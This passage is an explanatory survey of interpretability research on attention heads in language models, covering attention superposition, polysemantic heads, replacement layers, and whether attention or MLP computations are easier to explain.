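In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the attention scores came from two searches, one for any name and one for the name of an aunt or uncle. This is a looser match than in the textbook induction head, which looks for the same token. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from what the heads read at "Sally", the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names. To get this effect, they had to intervene on many heads, roughly 3–10% of them, partly because later heads compensated. When they froze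 the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many.

The method also partly explained how the model picked 1945 in the multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, which the earlier graph couldn't show. The heads that fetched the answer attended to "correct answer" features on that option, and steering those features supported this explanation. But error terms still hid much of how the model had built these features, so the hardest part left to explain is what happens in earlier layers.

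Attention scores can also combine features. A term a_s b_t is zero unless both features are active, so it works like an AND across two positions, while a gated neuron does the same at one position. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked whether a banana is yellow, one set of heads attended from the colour to "banana" if the two matched, and another set did if they didn't match. Kamath and colleagues found no clear sign that the model first worked out the banana's colour and then compared it with the colour in the question. When they replaced "yellow" with "red" in what these heads read at the query, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

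These explanations cover the attention scores but not the final attention pattern. If a position has a score of 3 and its only competitor has a score of 0, the position receives 95% of the attention. If both have a score of 3, each receives half. A full explanation must therefore include why the other positions scored lower, and Kamath and colleagues can find such effects only by manual inspection.

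Explaining attention also made the explanation of MLPs worse. Information can travel between two distant features through many chains of heads. With 32 heads per layer and the option of skipping any layer, there are about 39 million routes across five layers. To avoid tracing these chains, the researchers replaced transcoders with sparse autoencoders at every layer of the residual stream. As a result, the links through MLPs were no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt under study.

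### Computations spread over several heads

A single attention head can be as misleading a unit of analysis as a single neuron. Attention superposition is the idea that a layer performs more attention computations than it has heads by spreading each computation over several heads. Bushnaq and colleagues caution that a computation being spread over several heads doesn't prove this, because a layer could spread a few computations over many heads.

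The previous-token behaviour that induction depends on is a clear case of spreading across heads. One head in the model's second layer looked like a typical previous-token head, with about 60% of its attention on the token before. But the behaviour came mostly from a single pair of subcomponents, one in the query weights and one in the key weights, that extended across several heads. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had paid much attention to them. Removing any other query subcomponent made no noticeable difference. The heads seemed to copy mostly different information, so using several may let the model carry more information than one head could.

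Experiments with replacement layers suggest that such spreading is common. In *Progress on Attention*, a preliminary update from Anthropic, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained features that combine the patterns of several heads. When each feature was restricted to one head, two to four times as many had to be active at once to reach the same error, and the features were harder to interpret.

In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced each attention layer with thousands of small heads. Each small head writes in one direction, and only a few are active at each token. About a quarter of the small heads corresponded to several of the original heads. One in Pythia-160M, which performed induction only for the word "you", drew almost equally on two original heads. Both were ordinary induction heads, so the replacement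 may have split a general copying operation into one small head per word instead of finding a hidden computation.

*HeadVis* (2026), by Luger, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic, is more cautious than the company's earlier update. The researchers suspect that attention superposition occurs but know of no confirmed case in a real language model. A convincing case would be a behaviour that makes little sense in any one head but becomes clear across several heads together. Better reconstruction with several heads is weaker evidence because it doesn't identify such a behaviour.

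Researchers found a polysemantic attention head in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It connects the two tokens of a year such as 1776, connects the pieces of long words, and helps measure line width. A head can do this without superposition because it can write each result in a different direction. An MLP neuron has only one write direction, so later layers need other neurons to distinguish its meanings.

Even the attention pattern is a less reliable guide than the 2021 work suggested. In a text about a trip to Zambia, another head attended strongly from the "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had copied Zambia features to that "a", and the later head responded to the mismatch between the two countries. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The display showed which position mattered but labeled it "a", which gave no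 sign of the Zambia features the head had read there.

Luger and colleagues now consider attention heads harder to visualise than neurons. They also consider MLPs simpler to study, because a transcoder has the same form as an MLP layer and each of its features reads one direction and writes one direction. Researchers have no equally satisfactory replacement for attention. Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild attention patterns from pairs of single directions, but struggled to match the patterns closely with a reasonable number of active pairs. A study by He and colleagues found that replacement heads did much worse when each had fewer dimensions for computing its attention pattern.

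### Many interactions or poor tools

In principle, MLPs are harder to interpret than attention because a neuron can respond to a combination of any number of features. With 10,000 features, an attention score can depend on 100 million pairs of query and key features, but not on larger combinations. The same 10,000 features form about 167 billion groups of three alone. Researchers studying computation in superposition have also proved that an MLP layer can compute far more conjunctions than it has neurons, though nobody has shown that language models do so.

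Limiting interactions to pairs makes an exact description possible, but not a short one. Bilinear MLPs have this limit, and the larger ones still have too many interactions to read. Even the one-layer attention models of 2021 had this problem. Elhage and colleagues could calculate how one head's copying affected every possible next token, but with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table had 2.5 billion entries.

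The evidence suggests that most of the early gap came from researchers' tools and the questions they chose. MLP circuits shrank when researchers changed the units they measured, even though the models had not changed. Attention looked simple while researchers took its patterns as given, but became much harder to interpret when they asked where the patterns came from. The 2021 comparison was between the linear half of attention and the nonlinear step of the MLP. When researchers try to explain the nonlinear step in both, attention is not clearly easier to interpret.

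Better tools may not help where an MLP has memorised unrelated facts, such as which sport each athlete plays, because the shortest description of the lookup may be the full list of facts. Attention heads, by contrast, can move all of these facts by the same rule.
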